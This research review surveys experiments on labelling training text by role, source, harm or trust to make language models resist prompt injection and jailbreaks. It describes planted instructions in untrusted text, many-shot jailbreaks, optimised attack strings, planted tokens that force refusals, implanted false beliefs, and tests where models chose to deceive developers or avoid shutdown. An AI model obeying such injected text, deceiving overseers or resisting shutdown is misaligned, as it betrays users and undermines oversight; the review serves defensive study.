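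A later start (20% or 60%, depending on the test) worked best with ordinary sampling, while an immediate start usually worked best with SafeBeam. This is probably because SafeBeam's search depends on how accurately the model predicts the warning token, and an early start gives the model more practice. Measurements inside the models fit this explanation. The team trained simple linear classifiers to tell safe from harmful text using the models' last-layer activations. An earlier start made this slightly easier in models without the warning token and much easier in models with it. This is the best evidence in either study that the warning token itself has an effect, because the comparison doesn't involve the search.

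The result was different for deliberate attacks, which used a string of text optimised against each model to make it comply with harmful requests. SafeBeam held up far better in the models that started at 20% or 60% than in the one that started at 0%. A cleaner internal distinction between safe and harmful text did not make the model harder to attack.

The timing results are hard to apply to relabelling. Models that started later saw fewer rewritten and tagged documents, although the researchers note that safety did not simply rise with the number of these documents. The models also read different text before the switch, whereas a developer who delayed role labels would probably use the same text without them. Two findings still apply. The best schedule can depend on how the developer uses the labels afterwards, and the schedule that does best on ordinary tests can differ from the one that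 does best against optimised attacks.

### Marking hazardous sentences in a specialist corpus

The experiments so far add the tag to make unwanted output less likely in general. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) instead use a method called Token Inoculation to teach a model to give a hazardous answer to a question when a special token is present and to refuse the same question when it is absent. The provider then runs the model without the token. The aim is a model that refuses dangerous biology questions without refusing harmless ones that use the same vocabulary.

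The team worked with finished, instruction-tuned models, not with new ones. They first continued pretraining on 5,000 documents from a biosecurity corpus and 10,000 from Wikipedia. To decide which biosecurity sentences to mark, they collected sentences containing terms from laboratory genetics and sentences containing terms from clinical medicine. An encoder turned each sentence into a vector, and the team took the direction from the average clinical sentence to the average laboratory one:

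a = (μ_lab − μ_clinical) / ‖μ_lab − μ_clinical‖

The hazard score of a sentence s is the cosine similarity between its vector e(s) and this direction:

h(s) = cos(e(s), a)

The special token preceded every sentence that scored above 0.15, which was 40.5% of the sentences in the biosecurity corpus. The model received the token as input but was not trained to predict it, so the token's positions were in the set M from the previous section.

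Fine-tuning came next. The model saw 2,000 hazardous questions with the token in front of the answer, 500 of the same questions with a refusal and no token, and about 7,000 ordinary examples. The results for Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, were as follows:

| Training | Hazardous questions answered correctly | General questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
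| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU, a method for removing knowledge | 22.9% | 72.7% |

The general questions come from three parts of a standard exam: biology, virology and subjects outside science and engineering. Plain refusal training used the same refusals and ordinary examples but left out the hazardous answers. The resulting model refused more of the hazardous questions, but it also refused many harmless ones.

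Lee and colleagues also tested the method without the marks in continued pretraining, keeping the fine-tuning the same. The model then answered 36.9% of the hazardous questions, compared with 17.9% for the full method. Its score in virology, a neighbouring subject, was slightly higher without the marks, at 50.4% compared with 48.2%. Marking 25% or 86% of the sentences worked less well than marking 40.5%.

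An analysis of the model's internals suggests why. Fine-tuning alone made the token suppress refusal words such as "Sorry". The token made words from the hazardous subject more likely only when the marks had also appeared in continued pretraining. A developer using role labels would likewise hope that pretraining teaches the model what a label covers and post-training teaches it how to act on the label.

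Of these experiments, this comparison comes closest to a clean test of labels in raw text, but it used 15,000 documents and models that had already finished pretraining. The researchers list marking the corpus from the start of pretraining as future work.

Typing the token did not give users access to the hazardous answers. Qwen's refusal rate on hazardous questions rose from 86.3% to 88.8% when the software converted the typed text into the real special token, and to 97.3% when it split the text into ordinary tokens. Placing the real token at the start of the model's reply, which only the provider can do, raised accuracy on those questions to 80.4%.

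As a side effect, the typed token made the models refuse more questions. Qwen refused 77.7% of virology questions when the token was split into pieces, up from 25.3%. A version built on Llama 3.1-8B refused 99.2% of general-knowledge questions when a user's message contained the real token. Someone who could plant the token in a document might therefore stop an assistant from answering, even if they could not make it follow their instructions.

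### Marking bad tokens or leaving them out of the loss

A developer who knows that some training text is bad could also keep the text but exclude it from the loss, so that the model doesn't learn to write it. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares this option with marking the text. "Roles" in the title means each token's two uses in training, first as a target that the model has to predict, then as context for predicting later tokens. It doesn't refer to speakers.

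The team replaced about 10% of the tokens in a corpus with wrong ones. In one version the wrong tokens were random, and in the other a small language model chose them to fit the preceding text. They then trained models with the wrong tokens only as targets, only as context, or as both, and measured the damage as the increase in prediction loss on clean text. Plausible errors did less damage than random ones as targets but more as context, because a model can learn to ignore obvious nonsense in its context but can't easily detect a wrong word that fits.

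Excluding the wrong tokens from the loss means the model isn't trained to predict them, but it still takes them as input when it predicts later tokens. The alternative is to mark them in the input, which Yuan and colleagues did with the same design as the role vector described earlier, using one learned vector for correct tokens and another for wrong ones. The model predicts each token before it receives that token's mark, so the mark affects only later predictions.

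For plausible errors, the two remedies had very different results:

| Remedy | Damage undone in GPT-2 | Damage undone in SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding wrong tokens from the loss | −13% | −0.3% |
| Marking wrong tokens in the input | 39% | 41% |

A negative figure means the model did worse with the remedy than without it. Excluding the tokens also removed about a tenth of the training targets, which may explain some of the harm. Marks at random positions undid none of the damage in GPT-2, so the benefit came from knowing which tokens were wrong, not from the extra vectors.

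The experiment supports labelling doubtful text token by token rather than merely not training on it. It is also an unusually direct test of labels that the wording does not reveal, because the team chose incorrect words that looked right. But its labels were perfect, which no annotator's would be, and it measured only prediction loss. A model that predicts text better after a marked error may still act on a marked instruction.

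### Whether the effects survive post-training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence on whether what a model learns in pretraining lasts. They changed the documents in the corpus and used no tags. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, and the training text differed between models in only one or two sources. One model also trained on synthetic stories, articles and papers about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of its training text. Another trained on a similar amount of text about AI systems that behave badly.

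The test described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. Before post-training, the model trained on unmodified data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the good examples chose it 9% of the time. On questions about topics that the synthetic documents had not covered, the figures were 40% and 6%.

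All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The models still differed afterwards. When the system message included an instruction to behave well, the model trained on unmodified data chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the good examples.

Training on more examples of bad behaviour raised misaligned choices from 45% to 51% before post-training. After post-training, however, that model did better than the one trained on unmodified data. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour may have made the behaviour easier to correct in post-training. A developer would therefore have to test role labels after post-training, because their effect on the base model could shrink or reverse.

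Their post-training also put fairly little pressure on the behaviour being measured, because its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI. It did not include the reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers that leading developers now use. Post-training would put much more pressure on role behaviour, since every example conversation teaches the model something about how to treat users, tools and system messages. That could strengthen the habits learned from role labels if post-training uses the same markers, or replace those habits if it does not.

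In two of the tagging experiments, the token's effect survived later training. The warning token and SafeBeam kept working after fine-tuning on mathematics, though the token had also appeared in instruction tuning. With Token Inoculation, the effect survived training aimed at suppressing the behaviour linked to the token. Lee's team took a version of the model that writes out its answers and gave it an extra round of refusal training on jailbreak prompts. Its accuracy on hazardous questions was then 1.3% without the token and 43.6% with it, about the same as the original model's 42.7%.

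It is less clear that labels must be present throughout pretraining. In another comparison by Tice's team, post-trained models made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time when the good examples were added throughout training, and 15.2% when they were added only in the last 1%. Korbak's team found a clear advantage for starting early, but in much smaller models and without a chat-style post-training stage. A first test of relabelling could be done with little compute by continuing to pretrain an existing model on a few billion tokens with role labels, then giving it and an unlabelled control the same post-training.

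### From harm to roles

The scorers in these experiments could usually judge a sentence without reading the ones around it, because harm depends mostly on what a passage contains. Roles depend on the surrounding text, as the forum example showed. If a scorer labelled roles by reading one sentence at a time, a model trained on those labels would learn to recognise commands but not to tell who gave them.

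The code-style tags in Korbak's experiments are a partial exception, because whether a line breaks the style guide can depend on earlier lines. Tagging reduced these violations too, but a program could check the style rules exactly, and no such program exists for deciding whether a sentence is a quotation.

Harm tags also rarely conflict with the text they describe, because a scorer derived them from that text. A model can therefore rely on the wording alone, as it can with role markers in clean conversations. Korbak's hostile prompts come closest to a conflict, because they follow a "good" tag with text that invites a bad continuation. With these prompts, the tag made bad continuations less likely but did not reliably prevent them.

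Most of these systems also need only one setting at inference. Korbak's models always start with "good", Token Inoculation leaves its token out, and Yuan's models treat every token as reliable. An assistant with role labels would have to handle several labels in one conversation, and use the facts in a passage without following its instructions. None of the experiments tested that combination.

Only Lee's team tested what happens when an outsider imitates the tag, and the protection they found may not extend to role markers. Their model had learned to give hazardous answers only when the tag came directly before the answer, where users cannot write. A role marker has to work wherever a message or quotation begins, including next to text that an attacker wrote. Source labels avoid some of these problems because developers can take them from a page's address instead of its wording.

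## Pretraining experiments that add source and topic labels

A page's web address is the easiest source label to get, because the crawler has already stored it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put addresses in front of training documents to test whether a model would learn more from the same text.

### Web addresses in pretraining

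Their method, MeCo, has two stages. For the first 90% of pretraining, a line with the website's domain name precedes each document. The model reads this line but isn't trained to predict it, because predicting it slightly hurt results in early trials. For the last 10%, called the cooldown, the model trains on documents without this line.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. Ordinary pretraining on the same amount of text gave 55.7%. It took 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so adding the addresses reduced the data needed by a third. The researchers found gains in models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and with three corpora. A one-point gain is small and each figure comes from a single run, although the researchers estimate that repeated runs would vary little.

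The cooldown is used because a model can come to depend on its labels. A model trained with addresses throughout pretraining scored only 50.3% when tested without them, well below the ordinary model. Scattering the plain documents throughout pretraining also fixed the problem, with a score of 56.4%, but putting them at the end worked slightly better.

A developer using role labels should be wary of copying this step. Training without role markers just before post-training would give the model fresh practice at identifying speakers from their wording, the habit that relabelling is supposed to prevent. It would make more sense to keep the labels until the end of pretraining for roles that a chat template always supplies. Quotation labels, however, will often be missing when the model is used, so it would need some practice without them.

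MeCo models still responded to web addresses after the cooldown. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address for each test, such as one for a quiz site, and placed it before the questions. This raised the MeCo model's average score from 56.7% to 57.2% but barely affected the ordinary model. The choice of address mattered more when the prompt contained no worked examples. On commonsense questions, the MeCo model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address also made the model's free-form text less toxic.

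The invented addresses show that a label the model has never seen can work if it resembles familiar ones, so a rough imitation of a plain-text role marker might work too. The experiments did not include post-training, so they don't show whether the steering would survive it.

### Why scrambled addresses work

To find out what the model was getting from the addresses, the team repeated the 1.6-billion-parameter experiment with other labels:

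| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| Domain name | 56.7% |
| Full address | 56.8% |
| Ending of the domain only, such as "org" | 56.2% |
| Random string for each domain | 56.7% |
| Short topic written by a language model | 56.6% |

With the random strings, all pages from one website still shared a label, but the label gave no clue to what the website was. The model did just as well, which suggests that the main benefit comes from knowing which documents belong together. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn which groups are most useful and give them more weight, or that the grouping may help it organise what it learns, but their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

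A role marker therefore doesn't need a descriptive name, because the model can learn what an arbitrary token stands for from the text that follows it. Better test scores would also be weak evidence that a model had learned roles properly. Scores might rise with any labels that sorted the text consistently, even if the model hadn't learned to obey text in one group and only report text in another.

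The topics in the last row were two- or three-word phrases, such as "technology leader biography", written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They worked about as well as addresses, so labels based on content can replace labels based on source. But producing them took about 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly as much as pretraining the model that used them, and the researchers did not consider this practical.

At least one large released model has used document labels in pretraining. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model that uses 11 billion of its parameters for each token. Each of its training examples began with a readable line giving the example's content type, language, domain and source. At first, the model was trained to predict this line along with the text. The developers later removed the line from the loss, assuming the model had by then learned to use it.

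### Fine and coarse labels

Role labels would have far fewer possible values than web addresses. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, tested whether this matters by giving models coarse and fine versions of the same information. Their models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, with the labels left out 10% of the time. The scores are averages over nine tests:

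| Label before the text | Possible values | Average score | Tokens needed to match the unlabelled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 46.7% | 100 billion |
| Full address | One per page | 47.7% | 60 billion |
| Quality score, rounded | 3 | 46.6% | No saving |
| Quality score, to one decimal place | About 25 | 47.3% | 60 billion |
| Topic and format from fixed lists | 576 | 46.7% | No saving |
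| Topic and format in free text | Unlimited | 47.3% | 80 billion |

Labeling text with 576 categories did not reduce the amount of training data needed, so labeling it with a handful of roles might not either. But the number of categories can't fully explain this result, because a quality score with about 25 values did help. The fixed topic and format labels may not have helped because they were too easy to guess from a document's first few sentences.

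Role labels would also appear more often than these labels. Fan and colleagues attached one label to each document, or to each 4,096-token piece of a long one. A 1,000-token page divided into 20 spans would have 20 role labels, and their positions would show the model where the speaker changes. No experiment has tested whether many coarse labels like these have the same effect as one detailed label. In a single run, domain endings such as "org" gave the MeCo model half the benefit of full domain names, which is some evidence that coarse labels can help.

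Relabelling is meant to help control a model's output, not to save data. A label can do this even if it leaves test scores unchanged, as Korbak's experiments showed with harm tags that had only two values.

Adding provenance to each role label would make the labels more detailed but might not make them more useful. When Fan's team gave a model both the URL and the precise quality score, it learned faster at first but finished no better than with only one of them.

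The same team also tried placing the labels after the text and training the model to predict them. With free-text topics, the model again matched the 100-billion-token baseline after 80 billion tokens. Rounded quality scores now worked better than precise ones, with averages of 47.1% and 46.8%. The model had become very accurate at predicting the precise scores, and the researchers suspect that learning this task interfered with learning more useful skills. A small set of role labels might therefore work better after the text than before it. The drawback, as with any label the model has to predict, is that this would train it to infer roles from wording.

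Source labels may strengthen that skill even when the model doesn't have to predict them. The researchers trained small classifiers on the language models' internal states to identify which of 13 *Guardian* journalists had written an article. The classifiers did best with models trained with addresses or free-text topics, so these labels had apparently made the models more sensitive to writing style. Role labels could have the same side effect, which would help an attacker who imitates a user's style.

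Placing the same five meaningless tokens before every document raised the average score to 47.1%, so a relabelling experiment needs a control model trained with uninformative tokens where the role markers would go. The models also paid most attention to the opening characters that all addresses share, although those characters gave no benefit on their own. Strong attention to a role marker would therefore not prove that a model was using it.

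### When the label is missing

Real text has too many hidden properties to show exactly what a model loses when its labels are missing. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses artificial languages built from context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing one symbol with several others.

Each string starts as a single symbol. At each of five levels, a rule replaces every symbol with two or three new ones, and the model receives only the final string. Every level has two alternative sets of rules, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The full label for a string lists the set of rules used at each level.

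The researchers trained separate models with labels for none, one, three or all five of the levels. Half of the training strings had these labels and the other half had blanks in their place. In the test, the model received the beginning of a string without a label and had to complete it. The table shows how often the result was grammatical:

| Levels labelled in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
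|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

The models trained with detailed labels almost always failed when the prompt had only five tokens. Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction, as Castillo's team did for Wikipedia and Reddit, into how well the model can continue a string when it knows the label and how well it can guess the label from the prompt. Training with labels makes continuing the string easier to learn but gives the model less practice at guessing the label. In support of this account, linear classifiers applied to the internal states of the models trained with three or five labels could identify the grammar after five tokens only about as often as by chance.

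A longer prompt contains more evidence about the grammar, so the model can easily guess the label and use what it learned with the labels. On longer prompts, the models trained with one or three labels did slightly better than the unlabelled one, while the model trained with all five only caught up with it.

Without labels, all four models had almost the same next-token prediction loss, even at the fifth token. This loss is the usual measure of pretraining progress, so a developer who monitored only the loss would not notice that a model had become dependent on its labels.

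For role labels, some of this dependence would be welcome, because a model that is bad at guessing speakers from style should rely more on the marker. But the models could guess again once they had more text, and an attacker can make an injected passage as long as they like. The dependence would do the most harm with short, unmarked quotations. A model that had learned to rely on quotation labels might fail to recognise a quoted command of a few words inside a web page. The experiments used small models and artificial strings, so they show that such a failure is possible but not how common it would be in real text.

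### Tags written by another model

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* is the nearest published example of using a model to annotate pretraining text in pieces smaller than a document. Its method, annotation-anchored training, addresses a different problem, the tendency of post-training to make a model's answers too similar to each other.

The annotator, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, tagged each chunk of text between blank lines with details such as its topic, people and location. The tags went before the chunk:

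tags₁, chunk₁, tags₂, chunk₂, …

The new models had 0.6 to 2.5 billion parameters and learned to predict both the tags and the text. They therefore learned which topics, people and places were likely to come next, across the full range of text in the pretraining corpus.

Post-training used about 939,000 conversations, with tags before each assistant reply. The researchers left these tags out of the loss so that the narrower range of topics in the conversations would not replace the range learned in pretraining. To keep the format stable, they did train the model on tag names such as "topic", but not on the values, in 0.3% of examples. The finished model writes a set of tags first and then a reply that fits them.

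To measure diversity, the researchers asked the models for many stories and calculated the entropy of features such as the setting, the genre and the main character's name. Higher entropy means more varied stories. For the largest model, entropy was 8.56 after ordinary pretraining and fell to 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning. With annotation-anchored training it was 8.30, which avoided about 85% of the loss. Average scores on eight standard tests were almost the same with both methods.

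The team also fine-tuned models on sets of stories limited to 5, 14 or 48 topics. Fine-tuning on fewer topics narrowed the range of topics in the stories the models wrote, but much less with anchored training than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Most of the benefit depended on the model writing tags when in use. Without them, the largest model's diversity score fell to 7.01. The researchers also tried the anchored form of post-training on models with ordinary pretraining. These models were only about as diverse as ordinary fine-tuned ones, and the researchers concluded that the tags must be present in pretraining. But the models without annotated pretraining had to learn the tags during post-training, so the researchers kept the tags in the loss for them, which may account for some of the difference.

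This is still useful evidence for relabelling, because it shows that what a model learns from another model's labels on short pieces of text can persist through nearly a million post-training examples if the training loss excludes the labels. The main difference is that these models generate their own tags, whereas the software around an assistant would have to supply role labels. The method also tolerates annotator mistakes because it only needs a realistic variety of tags, while a role label is useful only if it is correct for the span it marks.

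Annotating the corpus of about 60 billion tokens took three days on eight H100 GPUs, while pretraining the largest model took two days. At that rate, annotating a trillion tokens would take about 9,600 GPU-hours, close to the earlier estimate for *propella-1*. The researchers point out that a developer can reuse the same annotations for models of any size.

### Labels for unreliable and false text

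A trust label would have to group documents and also affect how much weight the model gives their claims. Experiments on this second effect have had mixed results.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest sign that a label can affect what a model believes. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about famous people, replacing each person's name with a random string. Other training examples stated whom a string stood for, and each of these definitions began with one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and definitions with the other tag never did.

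In a second round of training, the model saw definitions of new aliases but no questions about them. All the definitions were correct, but some had the reliable tag and others had the unreliable one. The researchers then asked untagged questions about the new people. The model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag, and the difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. Because the questions had no tags, the tags on the definitions must have affected what the model learned, not just how it wrote after seeing a tag.

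In another version, the tags were right only 95% of the time. The model then absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more readily than true ones with the unreliable tag. It relied on the tags despite occasional errors, so text with the wrong tag could have undue influence.

The effect appeared only when the person's name came at the end of the definition, and it weakened when each training step used more examples. On the most direct test, definitions with a tag the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable tag, and the team could not explain why. When the researchers used "is" and "is not" as tags instead of random strings, the "is" statements had more effect on questions about who an alias was, but not on questions about that person's life. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy datasets and list a test on realistic training data as future work.

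In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that cakes normally bake at 450°F. The model came to believe many such claims, but it also brought them up in unrelated conversations. Putting a tag before each document, and leaving the tag out of the loss, made the model bring up the claims less often in those conversations without much reducing its belief in them.

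That tag was neutral and did not mark the documents as false. After training, a system message telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense also reduced its belief only slightly.

Training settings can also affect whether a belief stays attached to its label. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to believe any fact placed in a tag, using documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by a tag stating its fact. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on a new fact without mentioning the tag in 86% of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. It gave up these beliefs under pressure more easily than models trained on a single false fact.

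The researchers also tested whether the model treated the false facts as true when the tag was absent. This depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. At 6 × 10⁻⁵, the model treated the facts as true only with the tag. At two and four times that rate, it did so with or without the tag. A developer who tested only labelled text would therefore miss the difference. Pretraining often uses higher learning rates than these, but the rates aren't directly comparable because Sutradhar and Roger trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

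A model can also read a reliability label correctly and still fail to act on it. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarise two sources while ignoring the unreliable one. When the reliable source was Reuters, the unreliable one influenced 43% of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, 29% by GPT-4o and 24% by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports a more exact test, using multiple-choice questions with four options. The prompt included another predictor's answer and stated how often that predictor was right. An answer from a predictor that is right 25% of the time should have no effect, because guessing would do as well, and an answer from one that is never right should make the model less likely to choose that option. Both models tested moved towards the predictor's answer in both cases. They also moved further when the stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%. A developer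 who wanted several levels of trust could not assume that a model would rank them correctly from their names or numbers, and would have to train and test the model on each level.

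## Fine-tuning experiments with role and trust markers

Most research on teaching a model whom to obey uses fine-tuning, because the software around an assistant already tracks which text came from the developer, the user or a web page, and this provides correct labels. Researchers mark each part, plant instructions in the untrusted parts and train the model to ignore them. Attack success rates on standard tests then often fall close to zero. Relabelling would add markers to pretraining text but no simulated attacks, so these results support it only if the markers themselves contribute to the drop.

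### Early methods

Later experiments followed the pattern of StruQ (2025), which puts untrusted text in its own section of the prompt, between special tokens. StruQ starts from ordinary instruction-tuning data, in which each example pairs an instruction with a text to apply it to. It adds a second instruction to the text and fine-tunes the model to answer only the first.

SecAlign (2025) keeps this separation but gives each training prompt x two answers. The preferred answer y_w responds to the real instruction, and the rejected answer y_l responds to the planted one. Training minimises

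L = −log σ(β [log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))])

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the original model's probability, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the original did. StruQ only rewards the right answer, whereas SecAlign also penalises obeying the planted instruction.

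Two other methods change the vectors that represent the text. Instructional segment embeddings (2025) add to each token a learned vector for its level of the hierarchy, like the role vector R described earlier. ASIDE (2026) rotates the vectors of all tokens in the data, so the same word has a different input vector in a document than in an instruction. Both methods also fine-tune the model, because it has to learn what the signal means.

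In a small experiment on Llama 3, role vectors also helped against many-shot jailbreaks, in which a user's message contains a long fake conversation where the assistant keeps misbehaving. The fake examples influenced the model less after fine-tuning with role vectors than after fine-tuning on the same data without them. Adding the vectors at every layer worked better than adding them only at the input. However, the model became worse at continuing harmless number sequences, which, like the jailbreak, relies on the model learning from examples in the prompt.

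### A separate role for untrusted input

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, adapted SecAlign for assistants that use tools. They added an "input" message role to the usual system, user and assistant roles. The application puts all external text in the input role.

Applying the original SecAlign method to larger models revealed a serious fault. SecAlign always planted instructions at the end of the text, so a model could get its training examples right by ignoring the last instruction in the prompt, whatever its role. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for tool-using assistants, the system message contains some instructions and the user's request comes last. The model could therefore ignore the request and return an empty answer.

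Chen and colleagues moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning of the text. This raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%. They also replaced SecAlign's old training answers with ones the model had written before fine-tuning.

SecAlign's model had a reliable marker but learned an easier rule that fitted the training data equally well. The same could happen with relabelling. If most quoted commands in a corpus came after a colon, a model might learn to disregard commands after colons instead of learning what the quotation label means.

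The results for the 70-billion-parameter model were as follows:

| Test | Original model | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Web navigation tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| InjecAgent attacks that succeeded | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |

InjecAgent tests whether planted text can make a model call a harmful tool. SecAlign's 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence that it resists attacks, because it completed only 6% of its tasks and so rarely did anything an attacker could exploit. Meta-SecAlign completed more AgentDojo tasks than the original because it no longer produced unusable or endlessly repeated tool calls. The researchers could not explain why, and the other models they tested did not improve in this way.

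Chen and colleagues also asked the model to rewrite commands without carrying them out. Meta-SecAlign produced a correct paraphrase 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model. Fine-tuning had therefore made it better at handling commands as text, which is also the purpose of quotation labels.

### Labels that control attention

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, let the label limit which text the model can draw on. Their Provenance-Aware Transformers give every token one of four labels:

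- 0 for the system message
- 1 for the assistant's own earlier text
- 2 for the user's text and other content that the application permits
- 3 for untrusted text from outside

As described earlier, each token's input includes a role vector for its label, but here that vector is multiplied by a learned number α. Training can increase α if the word vectors grow so large that the role vector would otherwise have little effect.

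The labels also affect attention, the step in which each token gathers information from earlier ones. Token i gives each earlier token j a score:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d + B(label_i, label_j)

The vectors q_i and k_j come from the two tokens, and d is the number of entries in each vector. B is a four-by-four table of learned numbers that all layers share. At the start of the final training stage, its entries are −δ, a large negative number, where assistant or user text attends to untrusted text, and zero elsewhere. Because attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, this multiplies the untrusted token's weight by e^(−δ) before the weights are scaled to sum to one. If δ were 5, the multiplier would be less than 1%. The penalty covers user text as well so that untrusted text cannot influence the reply indirectly through a later user message.

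Training has two stages. The first adapts the model to the new parts, using 105,000 labelled examples of conversation, exam questions, mathematics and code, with no attacks. Two extra loss terms push the system and user vectors in different directions and favour a longer system vector. Without this stage, attacks were about as rarely successful as with the full method, but an AI judge preferred the Llama model's answers to the original model's only 28.7% of the time, down from 48.8%.

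The second stage uses 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contain attacks. Claude wrote short texts for a range of tasks, along with a one-sentence answer to each. Software then inserted instructions at random positions in some of the texts, following nine attack patterns. Each attacked text has the same target answer as its clean copy.

The team also fine-tuned models on the same data without the labels or the changes to the network. The table shows attack success rates:

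| Model and test set | Original | Fine-tuned without labels | Fine-tuned with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, attacks like those in training | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, PI-Attack | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B, DataSentinel | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Math-Tutor | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, PI-Attack | 43.6% | 17.8% | 0.03% |

On familiar attacks, the training examples alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The labels helped on the other test sets, which have different tasks and styles of attack, and they helped most where ordinary fine-tuning generalized poorly.

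This result is less useful than it looks because the training data gave label 3 only to the planted instruction and label 2 to the document around it. A real application could not label text this way without first detecting the attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the application gave label 3 to the whole web page, the attention penalty would suppress the useful content along with the attack. An assistant would then be unable to summarise the page.

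The researchers also placed jailbreak prompts in text with label 3 and an ordinary task in text with the other labels. The jailbreaks never succeeded, although they had worked up to 41% of the time on the original models. This is strong evidence that a label can override wording, but relabelling is meant to achieve something harder, since the model should read a passage closely without obeying it.

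The finished model depended on the attention table. When the team set the table to zero after training, between 68% and 90% of attacks on the Llama model succeeded, a higher rate than for the original model. This does not prove that the label vectors were useless, because the model had trained with the table in place, and so training put little pressure on it to use the vectors. A fairer test would train a model with the vectors alone.

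### The same examples with and without markers

The best evidence on what a marker adds comes from Joshua Penman's *Semantic Overlays*. Penman fine-tuned several versions of Qwen3.5-9B on the same examples and changed only the marker. Most examples asked for a simple task on a Wikipedia passage. In the attacked examples, a program had planted a trivia question or a command in the passage. Every version was trained to give the original model's answer to the clean passage.

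Three versions used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. One had special tokens around the passage, another had ordinary text delimiters and a note calling the passage untrusted, and the third had no marker.

The main test was SEP, short for "Should it be Executed or Processed?", which has 9,160 items. Each item adds a harmless question to an unrelated task, once in the trusted instruction and once in the passage. Software looks for a particular word that a correct answer would contain. This gives two measures:

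- utility = share of items where the model answers the question when it is in the instruction
- separation = among those items, the share where the model does not answer the question when it is in the passage

A good model needs both. One that ignores almost every extra question can have very high separation and very low utility.

| Version | Separation | Utility | AlpacaFarm attacks that succeeded | TensorTrust attacks that succeeded |
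|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.3% | 92.5% | 99.0% | 35.3% |
| Special tokens | 98.1% | 68.4% | 0% | 7.7% |
| Text delimiters | 97.4% | 80.3% | 0% | 12.2% |
| No marker | 97.8% | 63.8% | 14.4% | 11.6% |

AlpacaFarm contains a planted command to print a fixed phrase, delivered through four styles of attack. TensorTrust uses attacks that people wrote to trick a model into granting access without the right password.

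Separation was practically the same in all three fine-tuned versions, as their scores differed by no more than repeated runs of SEP can, which is about two points. The training examples were enough to teach this skill. SEP is also the test most like the training data, and Zhang and colleagues likewise found that labels made no difference on familiar attacks.

The version without a marker still had some role information. Penman put the task in the system message and the passage in the user message, so the chat template already separated them. The model could learn to ignore questions in the user message, or questions that did not fit the passage around them. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of adding a marker, not the total benefit of role information.

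On AlpacaFarm, about 30 of the 208 attacks fooled the unmarked version, while none fooled the two marked versions. Some of these attacks imitate the end of one message and the start of another, so a marker may have helped the model find the real boundary. This explanation is a guess, because Penman does not break down the unmarked version's failures by style of attack. Text delimiters did as well as special tokens, but none of the attacks forged the delimiters.

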